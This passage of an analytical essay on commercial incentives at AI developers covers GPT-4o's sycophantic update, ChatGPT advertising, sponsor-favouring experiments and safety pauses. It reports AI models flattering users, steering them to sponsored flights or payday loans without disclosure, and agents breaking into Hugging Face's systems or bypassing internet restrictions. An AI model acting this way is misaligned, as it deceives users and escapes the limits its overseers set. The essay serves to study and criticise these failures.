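| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If the weight starts at 0.2 and two separate changes each add 0.1, the honest reply still scores higher after either change alone, so testing each change separately reveals no problem. With both changes, the flattering reply scores higher, and training pushes the model towards it.

OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model looked good, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had instructed the model in its Model Spec to avoid it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite their concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

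The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, reproduced in a forum post called *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

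OpenAI acted quickly, withdrawing the faulty release in under a week, whereas Google has been working on page quality for seventeen years. OpenAI also promised to change its correction process by treating behavioural faults as grounds to stop a launch, even when user tests look good.

### What employees added

In its account, OpenAI says little about why it valued the favourable numbers so highly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By April 2025, the share of people who came back to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. OpenAI tested candidate versions on users, and four employees said that users preferred the replies of one, known as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

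Three employees also said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI had written that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be literally true if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a test result. But in OpenAI's account the company lacked a measure of sycophancy, while in the employees' account people whose job was to notice it had identified it, and managers gave more weight to usage.

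The return rate failed even though it resembles the measure that Kohavi and colleagues recommended for Bing. People may also come back to a chatbot because it praises them, so a measure that resists one kind of failure in a search engine can reward a different kind in a chatbot.

The withdrawal was also less complete than it looked. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Those improvements were useful to customers, so keeping them doesn't prove a commercial motive, but it left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of the same fault.

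Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from case reports how many of these crises would have happened without those conversations. OpenAI was in a poor position to know, because its investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence operations and weren't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

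An ordinary user test would probably have missed the problem even if somebody had been counting cases. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose 100,000 people test a new version while another 100,000 keep the old one, and the new version makes these signs 25% more common. The company would see about 88 cases with the new version and 70 with the old one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The same test would measure very precisely how much people liked the new version on average.

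GPT-5 was less likely to agree with users, and Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. So OpenAI corrected the fault more thoroughly within about four months. Some users complained that the new model was cold. In October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set several goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

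Google's search staff had argued over a similar target in 2019, but their query target came from a revenue plan, while Turley wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. The memo doesn't establish that anyone changed a reward signal to meet the goal. OpenAI's spokeswoman defended the measure by saying that people return to something useful. That is often true, but HH had raised the return rate six months earlier.

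Two months later Altman declared a "code red". Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* describes daily calls and temporary staff reassignments, much like Google's code yellow. But Google's emergency was over revenue, while Altman delayed OpenAI's advertising plans so that staff could improve ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). Google's Gemini models were catching up, and a company that can lose its customers has to care about quality, as the monopoly reading of the search case predicts. But this pressure is to improve the quality that customers notice. Turley wanted the assistant to feel "more intuitive and personal", and a flattering model might do well by that standard.

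OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, despite protests from the model's remaining users. According to Fortune (2026), only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day, perhaps 100,000 people. OpenAI showed some restraint in being willing to upset them, but it had little revenue at stake.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI delayed advertising only briefly. On 16 January, it announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would test ads on its free service and its cheapest subscription. It promised that the ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and that it would put users' trust and experience above revenue. The test began in the United States on 9 February (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026), and by 11 August OpenAI had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan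 and South Korea.

The ads are labelled and appear below the answer. OpenAI picks them by matching advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation, the person's past chats and the ads they have responded to before. It doesn't show ads to people it believes are under 18, or near subjects such as health and politics. Free users can turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages.

OpenAI's promise to keep answers separate from ads resembles Google's claim that Search is separate from Ads. Neither covers the number of ads, how they look, or which faults engineers fix first. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* mocks the idea that the ads are "visually separated" from answers when the two are so hard to tell apart. OpenAI also expects that people will soon be able to ask an ad questions before they buy. Suppose somebody asks the chat window in an ad for a holiday cottage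 whether the area is noisy. The reply is both an answer and part of an ad, so the promise of separation doesn't settle whose interest it should serve.

The promise about time spent goes further, because it restricts what the company may aim for. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) called it the hardest of OpenAI's promises to keep. It would still have allowed the goal in the October memo, because someone who opens ChatGPT for two minutes every day adds a daily user but hardly any time.

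OpenAI's subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, but every message adds to the company's computing costs, so any use beyond what persuades them to renew is an expense. When conversations carry ads, extra use can also bring in money, as extra searches do for Google. If a conversation costs one cent to run and earns an average of two cents from ads, a free user who has twice as many conversations brings in twice the profit.

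On 26 March OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. It didn't publish the measures, and the test had run for only about six weeks. Like ads blindness, a loss of trust could take much longer to appear, so the result is weak evidence about the long run.

Outsiders could fairly easily test OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Subscribers to the more expensive plans see no ads, so researchers could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions from free accounts and ad-free paid accounts, then compare how often it recommends advertisers. They would need to make sure that both accounts used the same model, and the comparison would miss any bias that OpenAI had trained into every version. But a large difference would be hard to explain unless advertising was influencing the answers.

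### When the chatbot itself has a sponsor

Other companies may not keep ads outside the answer. A travel site can instruct its chatbot to favour certain airlines, and Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such an instruction in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They had 23 models act as a booking assistant, with a system prompt that encouraged but did not require them to favour the site's sponsors. When a user asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a cheap one and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

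Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, models recommended it in 64% of trials when the user seemed well off and in 49% when the user seemed poorer. When users asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor, every model sometimes suggested a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but in about 65% of these cases the model didn't disclose that the alternative was sponsored.

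To separate the motives, Wu and colleagues fitted an equation much like a launch rule:

**log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α + β × (cheap fare − sponsored fare) / user's wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare**

β measures how much the model responds to the cost to the user, γ how much it responds to the company's gain, and α how much it favours the sponsor regardless of either. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but few responded consistently to the commission. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this part with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. The model followed a hint about whom to favour and barely responded to the amount of money involved.

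A travel agent's chatbot can fairly promote the agent's partners, as a human agent would, as long as the customer knows, so the undisclosed sponsorships are more troubling than the recommendations. Promoting a sponsor's harmful product is a different matter. When Maier and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders and then had a user describe money troubles, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o did so in all 200 trials. The researchers counted promotions by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", which would also catch a warning. They put such errors below 2% after reading 30 replies. That sample is too small to support such a precise estimate, but errors are very unlikely to account for most of the 200. GPT-5.1, a newer model, recommended the loans in 71% of Wu and colleagues' trials.

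Users can partly protect themselves. Maier and colleagues added a sentence to the user's message that asked for a neutral comparison table and told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. Sponsored recommendations by ten openly available models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. Telling the models only to pick the cheapest acceptable flight lowered the rate to 2.4%, so most of the improvement seems to come from users stating what they want. Users who ask for the best flight and don't suspect a sponsor don't get this protection.

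These experiments show the risk of letting advertisers influence a model's answers. OpenAI protects against this in ChatGPT by placing ads outside the answer, so the experiments don't measure those ads. To favour an advertiser in Google's organic results, engineers would have to change a ranking system that many colleagues understand. A company could make many of these models favour a sponsor by adding a sentence to the system prompt, and could remove it before anyone checked.

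### Pressure and restraint in 2026

By 2026 the leading developers had to decide whether to stop work on models that might be dangerous. In February Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more capable models safely. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that it had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

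A developer can defend such a rule on safety grounds, since a careful company that pauses may only let a careless one take the lead. But the rule also protects the company's sales, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted. The rule makes a pause least likely when competitors are close, which is also when the company would lose the most customers by pausing. The concern with search was weak competition, whereas strong competition is the problem here, because customers will leave a company that is late but won't necessarily notice one that is unsafe.

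OpenAI behaved differently later in the year. In July its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer on their own, broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. On 20 September another agent got around a restriction on internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model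 did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do.

The shelved release is good evidence that a developer under heavy commercial pressure can still hold back a product. OpenAI showed more restraint than in April 2025, when it launched a model despite its testers' doubts, but the circumstances were also different. Testers' feeling that a model is slightly off is easier to overrule than a test that an agent has plainly failed, and after a public break-in OpenAI knew what another would do to its reputation. Businesses that give an agent access to their own computers also want it to stay within its limits. OpenAI therefore showed restraint over a fault that customers would probably punish.

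### Where the comparison with search holds

People usually notice when a search fails, even if they blame themselves and try again, but someone whose bad business plan ChatGPT has praised has no reason to complain. Testers liked HH, and complaints began only after its general release, when users posted the most absurd replies they had received, such as its encouragement for a "soggy cereal cafe". People noticed the fault because it was extreme and they could compare replies. GG, whose flattery was milder, stayed in use for months. Complaints may therefore be less effective at correcting chatbots than search engines when the fault is one users enjoy.

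Whether safety and revenue move together depends on the fault. For sycophancy, the evidence suggests that they moved in opposite directions, since the flattering version brought people back and the safer one disappointed some of them. The launch model's result, that enough weight on revenue turns correction into harm, applies most directly here. For agents that exceed their limits, safety and revenue probably move together. When a developer pauses the training of a dangerous model, it bears the whole cost of the delay, while the benefit goes largely to people who aren't its customers. A developer's good record on agents that exceed their limits, such as OpenAI's in September, is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle the other two cases.

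Outsiders can measure AI models more easily than they could measure Google's ranking, because anyone can buy access to many models and ask them thousands of identical questions, as both groups of researchers did. But the results can be fragile. Maier and colleagues used one AI model to classify another's replies, and the rate of sponsored recommendations in the same replies was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which model classified them. A technical error in their first attempt had produced a rate of 4.7%.

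Companies can also change a model without changing its name. The same researchers found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsor in 45% of trials, compared with the 71% they inferred from the earlier study. They thought OpenAI had most likely retrained the model between the two studies, but they couldn't check. Questioning a finished model also can't reveal how much weight its developer gave to thumbs-up ratings, how the failed candidate models behaved, or who objected to the launch.

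### Outside checks

Three checks on AI developers were under discussion or in force by the autumn of 2026. Imagining them in place at OpenAI in April 2025 is the easiest way to see what they could do.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Embedded evaluators would mainly improve measurement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. An evaluator who knew the field could therefore have brought one to OpenAI before HH reached anybody. But managers at OpenAI overruled people inside the company who thought HH was wrong, and they could also overrule an outsider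 with no power to stop a launch. A right to publish would make the difference, because a company has more reason to listen to an objection it expects the public to read.

The White House accord of 29 September provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor who compared OpenAI's conduct in April 2025 with the company's own procedures would probably have found nothing wrong. OpenAI had run its automated tests, safety tests, vibe check and user test, and its procedures let managers ignore the vibe check. A month later, the auditor could have held OpenAI to a stricter rule, because the company had by then promised to block launches over doubts like those raised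 in the vibe check. Such audits are only as strict as the company's rules, and a company can rewrite its rules, as Anthropic did when it changed its policy in February.

The board committee is the part of the accord that could move the decision to someone else. Directors don't have to meet a December target for daily users, so they may find it easier to delay a launch than the manager who does. But they still answer to the company's owners, and they would depend on managers to tell them about anything that needed a decision, such as the objection raised in a chat channel in April 2025.

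Illinois requires audits by law, so a developer that falls behind a competitor can't drop them as it could a voluntary promise. Whether the audits also change the developer's incentives depends on the consequences of failing one. A company that chooses and pays its auditor and loses nothing by failing will treat the audit as a formality, but managers have a financial reason to fix faults beforehand if a bad result would delay a launch or expose the company to a large penalty.

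Lawsuits act on the incentive more directly than any of these checks. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for weeks before his death. If courts make a developer pay for such harm, a version that brings people back by flattering them can lose money even as usage rises. But a suit comes after the injury, and families have to prove what the chatbot contributed. To do that, they need the same records an evaluator would want before launch, including test results, reward signal weights and the objections that managers overruled.
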